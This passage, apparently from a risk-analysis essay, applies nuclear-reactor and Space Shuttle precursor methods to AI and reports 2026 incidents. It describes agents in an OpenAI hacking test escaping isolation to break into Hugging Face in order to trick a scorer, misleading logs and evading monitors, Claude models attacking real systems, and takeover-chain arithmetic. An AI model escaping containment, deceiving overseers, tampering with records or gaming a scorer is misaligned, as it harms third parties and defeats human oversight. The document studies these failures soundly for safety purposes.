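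They also define a completeness factor, P_K/P_T, which is the share of the total risk that the model includes. Here it is one third. For the Shuttle's first flight it was (1/42)/(1/12), or 29%. NASA's ratio is the inverse of this factor, so a ratio of 5 means the model includes 20% of the risk.

The formula estimates the risk from unknown causes by subtracting the modelled risk from the analyst's belief about the total, so the result is only as good as that belief. For rockets, there is plenty of evidence to base it on. Everett and Dezfuli note that even mature rockets have rarely done better than one failure in 200 launches, so a claim of less than 1 in 500 for a new one would be hard to believe. Sometimes the PRA figure is higher than the analyst's figure for the total, which makes the unknown risk negative and means that at least one of the two inputs is wrong.

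One practical use of the extra branch is that it lets successful flights lower the estimated risk noticeably. A standard PRA hardly changes after ten successful flights, because it already assumes that most flights succeed. But if the analyst's belief about the total failure probability is a beta distribution with α = 6 and β = 14, ten successful flights lower its mean from 0.3 to 0.2. If P_K stays at 0.1, P_U falls from 0.22 to 0.11.

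Allowing for unmodelled causes can also change which part of a system looks most dangerous. Suppose an engine with a long record has a known risk of 1%, and the analyst thinks the model includes 80% of its total risk. A new heat shield has a known risk of 0.5%, but its model probably includes 20% of the total. The total risks are then 1.25% for the engine and 2.5% for the heat shield, so the heat shield should get more of the testing, though an ordinary probabilistic risk assessment would rank it second.

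### Why the multiplier may not carry over to AI

Most of the factors that raise UU risk are present in AI development. The technology is new, agents connect to many other systems, developers build larger models than anyone fully understands, and companies compete to release them first. On NASA's scale this suggests a ratio of 5 or even 10, which would raise the rogue-deployment tree's estimate from once in 1,000 years to once in 200 or 100.

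But the tree doesn't meet NASA's conditions for using the scale, because there was almost no data for its last two steps. Its largest error might also be much bigger than a factor of ten. Allowing for agents that were unexpectedly skilled at every step raised the expected number of lasting rogue deployments about 400-fold, without adding any new scenarios.

A multiplier also fails when the known risk is close to zero. If analysts believe agents can't yet do something, they will give it a probability near zero, and five times that is still near zero. Everett and Dezfuli's formula avoids this problem, since P_U equals P_T when P_K is zero. But the formula requires an estimate of P_T, and AI has no equivalent of thousands of past rocket launches to base one on.

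AI development differs most from the launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues studied in what happens after the first failures. In those programmes, engineers dealt with each unexpected cause of failure soon after it appeared, and the machine stayed mostly the same, so the ratio could fall to 1 after about 125 flights. AI developers also fix faults, but each replacement model may have abilities, and therefore ways of causing harm, that nobody had reason to list before.

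Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model's total risk is five times its known risk, that fixes halve the UU part every two months, and that the developer releases a new model every four months. The ratio of total to known risk falls from 5 to 2 between releases and returns to 5 with each new model, so it never reaches 1, however many years of experience the developer has.

This contrast is one of degree. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that any change to a machine can introduce new ways of failing, as the Shuttle's foam did. They call the idea that a PRA describes the mature system "a hope, rather than an insight", because some UU risks may be impossible to remove. Some safeguards around AI models, such as monitoring software, isolated test environments and access rules, can also stay in use for years across model releases, and developers can improve them much as engineers improved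 the Shuttle. The ratio for failures of those safeguards might therefore fall over time, even if the ratio for the models' own behaviour doesn't.

### Measuring the ratio for AI

To measure such a ratio, developers would have to write down before each release which kinds of harmful incident they expect and how many of each per million tasks. Someone independent would then count the incidents and the tasks. If a developer's list implied 6 incidents and 20 happened, the ratio would be 3.3 and the completeness factor 0.3. The counters would also record whether each incident was of a listed kind, which would show whether the developer had mainly rated known causes too low or missed causes. If it had mainly missed causes, better estimates of the listed ones would not have helped much.

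With 20 incidents, the 95% range for the ratio would be about 2 to 5, much narrower than the range from three core melts. Reaching 20 would mean counting fairly minor incidents, such as an agent using a password it had no permission to use. A ratio from minor incidents might not apply to a lasting rogue deployment, which requires several safeguards to fail together. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether the ratio rises with severity among observed incidents. They would also need data from many successive releases to measure how far the ratio falls while a model is in use and how far it jumps when a new model replaces it.

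Undetected incidents would make the measured ratio too low. Rocket explosions are obvious, but an agent that evades monitoring leaves nothing to count. Developers could estimate the size of this error by having testers secretly stage incidents and measuring what share the monitors catch. If they caught half of the staged incidents, and real ones were no harder to detect, the true ratio would be about twice the measured one.

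## Learning from near misses in reactors and spacecraft

Three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years are too few to give a precise accident rate. But reactors have had thousands of smaller failures, in which a pump didn't start, a valve stuck or a storm cut the outside power, and other safeguards kept the core cool. Engineers call such an event a precursor if it would have become an accident if further safeguards had failed. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so analysts can use them to estimate how often accidents will happen and to identify which safeguards need work.

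Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse precursors with the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The agency began in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, and its Accident Sequence Precursor program has run ever since.

### From an operator's report to a probability

American reactor operators must by law report safety-related failures and departures from the conditions of their licence. Under the process described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory in Idaho reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and screens out about 85%. It keeps those that describe, for example, a loss of outside power, the failure of a safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications. An NRC analyst can dismiss some of the rest with a simple calculation. For the others, the analyst adjusts the plant's own risk model,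 with its fault trees and event trees, to match what happened. The analyst enters failed equipment as failed, but allows for the chance that staff could have repaired it in time. The plant's operator then has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

If the event disturbed the reactor, as a loss of power does, the analyst calculates a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was broken but not needed, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. On either measure, an event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

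*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984) describes a fault that staff at one plant found in a circuit that should have responded to a drop in voltage. The analysts judged that the fault had left the plant without emergency power for 7.5 hours. Outside power stayed on throughout, and they calculated what could have happened if it had failed.

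| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power during those 7.5 hours | 0.000024 |
| It can't switch to running on its own main generator | 0.75 |
| Staff can't restore emergency power in time | 0.34 |
| The backup supply of cooling water fails without emergency power | 0.12 |
| **All four** | **0.0000007** |

In the third row, the analysts treated the equipment failure as certain. Emergency power fails about once in 2,800 times in the ordinary model, but here only the 34% chance of not repairing it remained. They then subtracted the risk the plant would have run in those hours anyway, which was about 300 times smaller. At 7 in 10 million, the event would fall just short of today's threshold. The same fault lasting 30 days would have come to about 7 in 100,000, well above the threshold.

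The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a much more serious precursor in 2002. Leaking coolant had corroded a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The analysts also counted two other faults: a sump that debris might have clogged and pumps that might have failed when recirculating water. All three could have contributed to the same accident, because if the lid had given way, the plant would have needed the sump and the pumps to keep the core cool. The NRC estimated that the faults raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. As of July 2024, it listed no later event as a significant precursor.

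### From precursors to an accident rate

To estimate how often accidents happen, analysts add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the operating time:

accident rate ≈ (sum of conditional core damage probabilities) / (reactor-years).

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident and loses outside power 50 times. The backup generators start on 49 of those occasions. On the other one they all fail, but the operators restore the outside supply before the core overheats, which they manage 80% of the time. The record gives the generators a failure probability of 1 in 50, or 2%. Each of the 49 ordinary losses of power therefore has a conditional core damage probability of 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, while the close call has one of 0.2. The estimated rate is

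(49 × 0.004 + 0.2) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0004 per reactor-year,

or about once in 2,500 reactor-years. Without the precursors, the rule of three could rule out only rates above 1 in 333.

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, made the first estimate of this kind for American reactors. From about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, they selected 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 had a conditional probability of severe core damage of roughly 1 in 1,000 or more. They estimated that severe core damage had occurred at a rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or once in about 220 to 590 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The gap caused an argument, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a core can suffer severe damage without melting.

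### The industry's objections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. It said that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, that some of the failures didn't belong in the count, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) set out the NRC's response. Much of the disagreement was about three events.

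| Event | Weight in the 1982 study | Weight in INPO's review |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

The fire at Browns Ferry began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and it disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. INPO and the study's team analyzed the fire with similar event trees, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 100 because they disagreed about how likely staff were to keep the core cool by other means. Nobody could settle the disagreement by looking at the outcome, since the staff had succeeded.

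INPO's treatment of Three Mile Island is harder to defend. It spread the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years worldwide, instead of the study's 432 in the United States, but didn't look for precursors in the extra years. It also gave credit for safety improvements made after 1979, although the study was estimating the risk before they were made. When Minogue compared the two sets of figures on the same basis, they differed by a factor of 4 to 7 rather than 30.

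Some of the industry's corrections were clearly right. The owner of the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin pointed out that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems, and fixing the mistake cut one precursor's probability from 1.8% to about 0.01%. NRC staff also noted that a few unusually risky plants could dominate an industry-wide average, so the average might describe those plants better than a typical one.

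The original study gave no formal uncertainty range, but its preface suggested that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. One accident in 432 reactor-years, taken alone, gives a similarly wide 95% range for the rate, from once in about 80 reactor-years to once in about 17,000. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, recommended treating the estimate as an indicator of past performance, useful for comparing one period with another. They worked for Science Applications, Inc., the company that had done much of the original study.

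Cottrell and colleagues' 1984 report gave a revised figure of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 and an estimate of 0.16 per 1,000 for 1980 and 1981. Precursors were about as common in the later period, but each was less likely to have led to an accident. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. Sattison (2004) warns in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the NRC changed its selection rules and risk models so often that its annual reports can't show an overall trend.

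Analysts can rank precursors more confidently than they can add them up to estimate an accident rate. In April 1974, clogged strainers at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin left backup cooling pumps without enough water. The same thing happened at Kewaunee, another Wisconsin plant, 19 months later. Each event had about a 3% chance of leading to core damage. The operators of both plants later removed the strainers, and they could see this was worth doing without knowing the industry's average accident rate.

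### Counting the same failure twice

The worked example above contains a mistake that also affects the real estimates. With a 2% chance that the generators fail and a 20% chance that the operators then fail too, 50 losses of power should produce an average of 50 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.2 accidents, but the conditional probabilities add up to 0.4. The sum counts the generators' single failure twice, once as the source of the 2% in the 49 ordinary events and again as an event of its own.

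Counting each actual accident as 1 makes the problem worse. With the same probabilities and a very long record, the sum would be almost three times the true number of accidents, because each accident would count in full on top of the chances already assigned to the milder events. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) object to giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1 for this reason. The relief valve that stuck open there might have closed, so the same starting event wouldn't have damaged the core every time.

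Adding faults found during tests can also count the same failure twice. A generator that fails a test makes an accident more likely, but analysts may already have used that failure to calculate how often generators fail when the power goes out. Cottrell and colleagues therefore included only precursors in which something had disturbed the reactor. The 1982 study acknowledged that double counting might have made its estimate up to three times too high, and the NRC's reactor licensing office thought the error could be considerably larger. The agency's outside advisers concluded that none of the proposed corrections was clearly right.

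In the 1990s Vicki Bier, and later Johnson and Rasmuson, developed Bayesian methods for precursor data. In a simple Bayesian analysis, each step on the path to an accident has its own prior, and each observation updates only the step it belongs to. In the example, the Jeffreys prior and one failure in 50 give the generators a failure probability of 1.5/51, or 2.9%. For the operators, suppose the analyst starts with a beta prior with α = 1 and β = 4, which has a mean of 20%. Their one success lowers it to 1/6, or 17%. The accident rate is then

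0.05 × 0.029 × 0.17 ≈ 0.00025 per reactor-year,

or about once in 4,000 reactor-years.

This calculation uses the generators' failure only once. It also shows that the record leaves the generators' failure probability very uncertain, with a 90% range of about 0.4% to 7%. The answer still depends on the priors, especially for the last safeguards, which have the shortest records because reactors hardly ever need them.

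### Seals and foam on the Space Shuttle

The warning signs before both Shuttle accidents were precursors too, but NASA's managers tended to treat them as evidence of safety. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers had found heat damage to these seals on 7 of the 23 flights whose boosters they could inspect. In one case the gas had eroded a third of the seal's radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant something was wrong and could not be used to measure the remaining margin.

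The safe returns were also statistically weak evidence. Seven flights with damaged seals and no losses rule out only loss rates above 35% per damaged flight, at 95% confidence.

In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analyzed the space shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. Challenger launched at 31°F (about −1°C). Using only data from before the accident, the statisticians estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at that temperature, and about 2% at 60°F. The people who debated the launch the night before had concentrated on the flights with damage, which on their own show no clear link between damage and temperature. The link appears only when the undamaged flights are included, because all of them launched at 65°F or warmer.

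Falling foam was even more common. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that the fuel tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. NASA had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece struck one of the boosters on Atlantis. Managers decided not to class the strike as an anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. Two flights later, foam from the same part of the tank punctured Columbia's wing.

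### Why people find near misses reassuring

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in experiments published in 2008. In one, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges people this way will reward decisions that nearly caused a disaster.

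In other experiments, participants decided whether to take a risk, such as driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than those who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the situation feel less dangerous, and that this feeling can differ from the calculated risk.

Near misses can justify more trust in a safeguard if it works on, say, 500 occasions when it is the last one left. But a handful of near misses provides little evidence about the last safeguard, while each one shows that the earlier safeguards failed. The NRC's procedure gives some protection against false reassurance because it requires analysts to calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, even when the event ended well.

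### What the method needs

Precursor analysis requires a model of the path from the event to the accident. Without one, analysts can count near misses but can't tell a 1 in 10 chance of disaster from a 1 in 10 million chance. The model may also omit the path an event took. For one of the two main types of American reactor, about 47% of Cottrell and colleagues' estimate for 1980 and 1981 came from events that didn't easily fit their standard event trees. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of the notable precursors between 2000 and 2010. Investigating precursors can reveal such gaps before an accident does.

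The method also depends on people reporting their failures. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant and can impose heavy penalties, so Sattison considers compliance practically complete. But operators report only what the rules cover. In the early years the rules didn't cover the loss of a reactor's main water supply, which happened more than once a year at some plants, so analysts had to estimate that part of the risk separately. A change in the rules can also make precursors seem more or less common even when the plants' safety hasn't changed.

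Analysts also need the total operating time for the same plants and years as the precursor count. Ten precursors in 100 reactor-years imply a much higher risk than ten in 10,000.

Accidents have to pass through some of the same stages as near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which escaped serious harm. The NRC now estimates that the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. A relief valve also stuck open in the accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, and a proper analysis of the first event could have warned the operators there.

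Some accidents have no such earlier stages. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused disabled most of the backup generators within an hour. At the neighbouring Daini plant, one of the four outside power lines survived and operators kept control, but this near miss happened on the same day, too late to serve as a warning. Wheatley and colleagues caution that precursor estimates may not fully capture rare events more severe than a plant's designers planned for.

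Suppose a plant's true accident rate is 20 in a million per year, half from chains of equipment failures and half from floods that would disable every safeguard at once. Precursors would reveal only the equipment risk. If engineers used them to prevent 90% of the equipment accidents, the estimate based on precursors would fall from 10 to 1 in a million, but the true rate would still be 11 in a million.

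## AI incidents as near misses

AI researchers have no accepted equivalent of the NRC's method for calculating how close a reactor incident came to disaster. Many AI incidents occurred in 2026, and the most serious began as a routine test at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it was measuring how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in environments that should have had no route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

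The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. On 8 July, agents used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have material that would help them pass, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems.

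METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week and 700 joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

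Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's network, and by the next day staff had connected it to the intrusion. They stopped the test, and by 25 July they had also stopped all training and use of the research model.

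OpenAI had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. The June decision to let the test continue resembles NASA's decision not to class the foam strike on Atlantis as an anomaly.

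### What failed and what held

Both the isolation and the response to the early warnings failed. OpenAI already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had mainly used it on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's assessment of its own system, made in hindsight. In October, METR announced that two researchers had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

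The safeguards on OpenAI's public products were mostly absent during the incident, so it didn't test them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from one of those products, and the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold.

Other defences worked. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intruders, and the company found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to alter records of their actions, but investigators didn't see them change the original transcripts. OpenAI also shut the models down, although its staff didn't find and stop the last version of the research model until 29 July.

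A lasting loss of control would have required much more. The agents would have needed to aim at staying in operation, but they were trying to pass a test. They could run programs on Hugging Face's machines, but the models directing those programs ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents would also have needed a working copy of a model somewhere else. They would then have had to hide that copy from investigators and keep it running while OpenAI and others tried to shut it down. Because the agents were seeking test answers, the July incident provided little evidence about whether these last obstacles would stop agents that were trying to overcome them.

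### METR's collection of smaller incidents

Precursor analysis also needs the milder cases. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of companies' models, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

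METR rates each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do, for example by breaking out of a test environment or using resources that weren't meant for it. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown.

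Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the pattern behind these cases. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

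The July incident mostly fits this pattern, on a much larger scale. But the finding about logs now looks less certain, because agents deliberately made the record of a command misleading in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. The examples were easy to spot, and the agents were usually trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person, but a developer can't count on either being true next time.

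METR's collection shows what kinds of incidents occur, but it can't show how common they are. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on its new models, and three come from OpenAI's public writing. This difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR also chose its own 18 cases because they were interesting, after finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

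### What a reactor analyst would find missing

NRC analysts work from a risk model of each plant, but there is no agreed model of the path from an AI incident to a catastrophe. METR's tiers rank incidents by severity but don't give the probability that any of them would have ended in disaster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting causes into features of the system, its surroundings and its reasoning. This would help investigators explain an incident, but it wouldn't let them calculate how close the incident came to catastrophe.

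Reactor analysts also know how many reactor-years of operation produced their precursors. Nobody has a comparable count of agent-hours for the AI industry, and even a single company's figures can be hard to interpret. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude's prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

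The transcripts that the search had missed contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. An analyst needs the rate among runs in which Claude had instructions to attack something and had internet access by mistake, and neither figure gives that. Many of the 481 million transcripts came from unrelated work, so dividing by all of them makes the rate too low.

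Reporting by reactor operators is nearly complete, but AI incidents can go unnoticed even by their victims. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Other developers may have had such failures without disclosing them.

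AI models also change too fast for a long record to build up. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An accident rate based on Mythos 5 would already be out of date for the newer models.

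AI researchers can rerun a model many times from a chosen point in an incident, whereas nobody could repeat the Browns Ferry fire to find out how often the staff would have saved the core. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Anthropic first treated this as an encouraging sign. But when it reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

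Reruns can therefore supply some of the conditional probabilities that precursor analysis needs. They work best for estimating what the model would do, and are less useful for estimating how quickly a victim would notice or whether a shutdown would succeed. The model may also behave differently if the rerun looks like a simulation.

### How far the estimate can move

The invented event tree for a rogue deployment can show how much a precursor estimate depends on the conditional probability assigned to each incident. The tree had four defences, each with a 10% chance of failing. An analyst might decide that in July the agents got past the first two, by evading monitoring and gaining computing power outside OpenAI's control. The agents would still have had to keep themselves running for weeks and survive attempts to shut them down.

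If the defences fail independently, the chance that the last two would also have failed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100. But the earlier example also considered a 10% chance that agents are much more skilled than their developers believe. In that case each defence fails 80% of the time, and otherwise about 2.2% of the time. Getting past two defences is strong evidence that the agents are in the skilled group:

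P(skilled, given two failures) = (0.1 × 0.8²) / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022²) ≈ 99.3%.

The chance that the other two defences would fail is then about 0.993 × 0.8², or 64%.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the agents would have tried to keep running. The analyst could instead treat the agents' aims as another safeguard, and suppose that only 1 in 100 such groups would try.

| Would the agents try to keep running? | Defences fail independently | Defences tend to fail together |
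|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 1 in 100 | 64% |
| 1% chance | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160 |

With one such incident a year, the estimated rate of lasting loss of control ranges from once in 19 months to once in 10,000 years. All four estimates use the same facts about what happened in July, yet they span a factor of 6,400. The industry and the NRC's contractors differed by a factor of about 100 over the Browns Ferry fire. The range would be wider still if some analysts argued that, because the agents didn't run a model on outside machines, they never really got past the second defence.

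Collecting more minor incidents would hardly narrow this range. If each of METR's 44 incidents had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to disaster, together they would add only about 0.00004 to the total. It would help more to run exercises in which staff hide harmless agents on a company's computers and a separate team tries to find them and shut them down. Researchers could also rerun real incidents to test whether the agents would have gone further if they had seen a way to stay in operation.

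### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

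The California law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. According to KQED, the reporting requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A similar rule for nuclear plants would require operators to report meltdowns but not most near misses, such as stuck valves.

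The reports California receives won't be enough to calculate an incident rate, because the law doesn't make developers say how many tasks their agents performed. Nor do developers have to say which safeguards were working. The state's form has to ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the state must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Large developers also have to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn something from these summaries about risks that haven't yet caused harm, but they are confidential too.

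New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's usual deadline is longer. For estimating risk, whether near misses count as incidents matters more than the reporting deadline.

For now, most of the useful detail comes from companies that choose to publish it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI in the days after its first announcement. The company later released a long technical report and gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not how well the safeguards had worked, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of how the safeguards performed.

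METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what such an investigation should establish, including whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Knowing this would help an analyst choose between the two rows of the table above.

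### Warning or reassurance?

Some people see the 2026 incidents as evidence that disaster is close. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Platformer). In the same essay, Cotra found both the agents' motives and their achievements more concerning than expected (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). The agents had often helped one another even when doing so didn't advance their own tasks.

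Agents that have completed half the steps to a disaster don't necessarily have a 50% chance of causing one. Suppose a takeover requires six steps, each with a 10% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. Agents that have completed three have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the rest. But if the steps depend on the same skills, the first three successes make the others much more likely, as in the right-hand column of the table.

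Others find the incidents less alarming. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agents simply cheated at their task rather than running amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete it. They agree that the agents weren't pursuing malicious goals of their own. The known damage was also limited, and both developers tightened their security and monitoring afterwards. In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls and further work on its models' behaviour could overcome this type of risk.

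Anthropic's later investigation weakened part of the case for optimism. In July the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because Claude often called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic then concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

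The record is better evidence that failures surface early than that developers fix them in time. OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in, yet its repairs in early July kept agents off the internet for only about two days. Its later changes went much further and included removing the internal service from the test environment. Whether they are enough depends on how quickly new models find other routes, just as the Shuttle's safety depended on more than repairing the booster seals.

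## Eliciting probabilities from experts

In the event tree for a rogue deployment, the chance that agents would survive shutdown attempts came almost entirely from judgement. Reactor and spacecraft analysts face similar gaps and usually fill them by asking specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. Analysts write questions precise enough that every expert interprets them the same way, train the experts to put numbers on their uncertainty, and combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance. Some analysts also test how well the experts quantify their uncertainty, which ordinary polls almost never do.

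A risk estimate can depend heavily on which experts are asked. The Space Shuttle's managers put the chance of losing a vehicle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA's later reconstruction put the risk of the early Space Shuttle flights at about 1 in 10. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore too low by a factor of ten, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000. Averaging the two estimates would not have helped much. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 200, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 3,000. Neither average uses any evidence about which group deserved more trust.

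### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to get such evidence, now known as the classical model. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say its distinguishing feature is that it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. Experts answer the questions that analysts care about and test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

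For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should fall below the first 5% of the time, below the second 50% of the time and below the third 95% of the time. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After M test questions, the analysts calculate the share of true values that fell in each interval and compare it with the share the expert predicted:

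D = 2M × sum of [actual share × ln(actual share / predicted share)].

D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, assuming the questions are independent.

An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question it is

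sum of [interval's probability × ln(interval's probability / interval's share of the whole range)].

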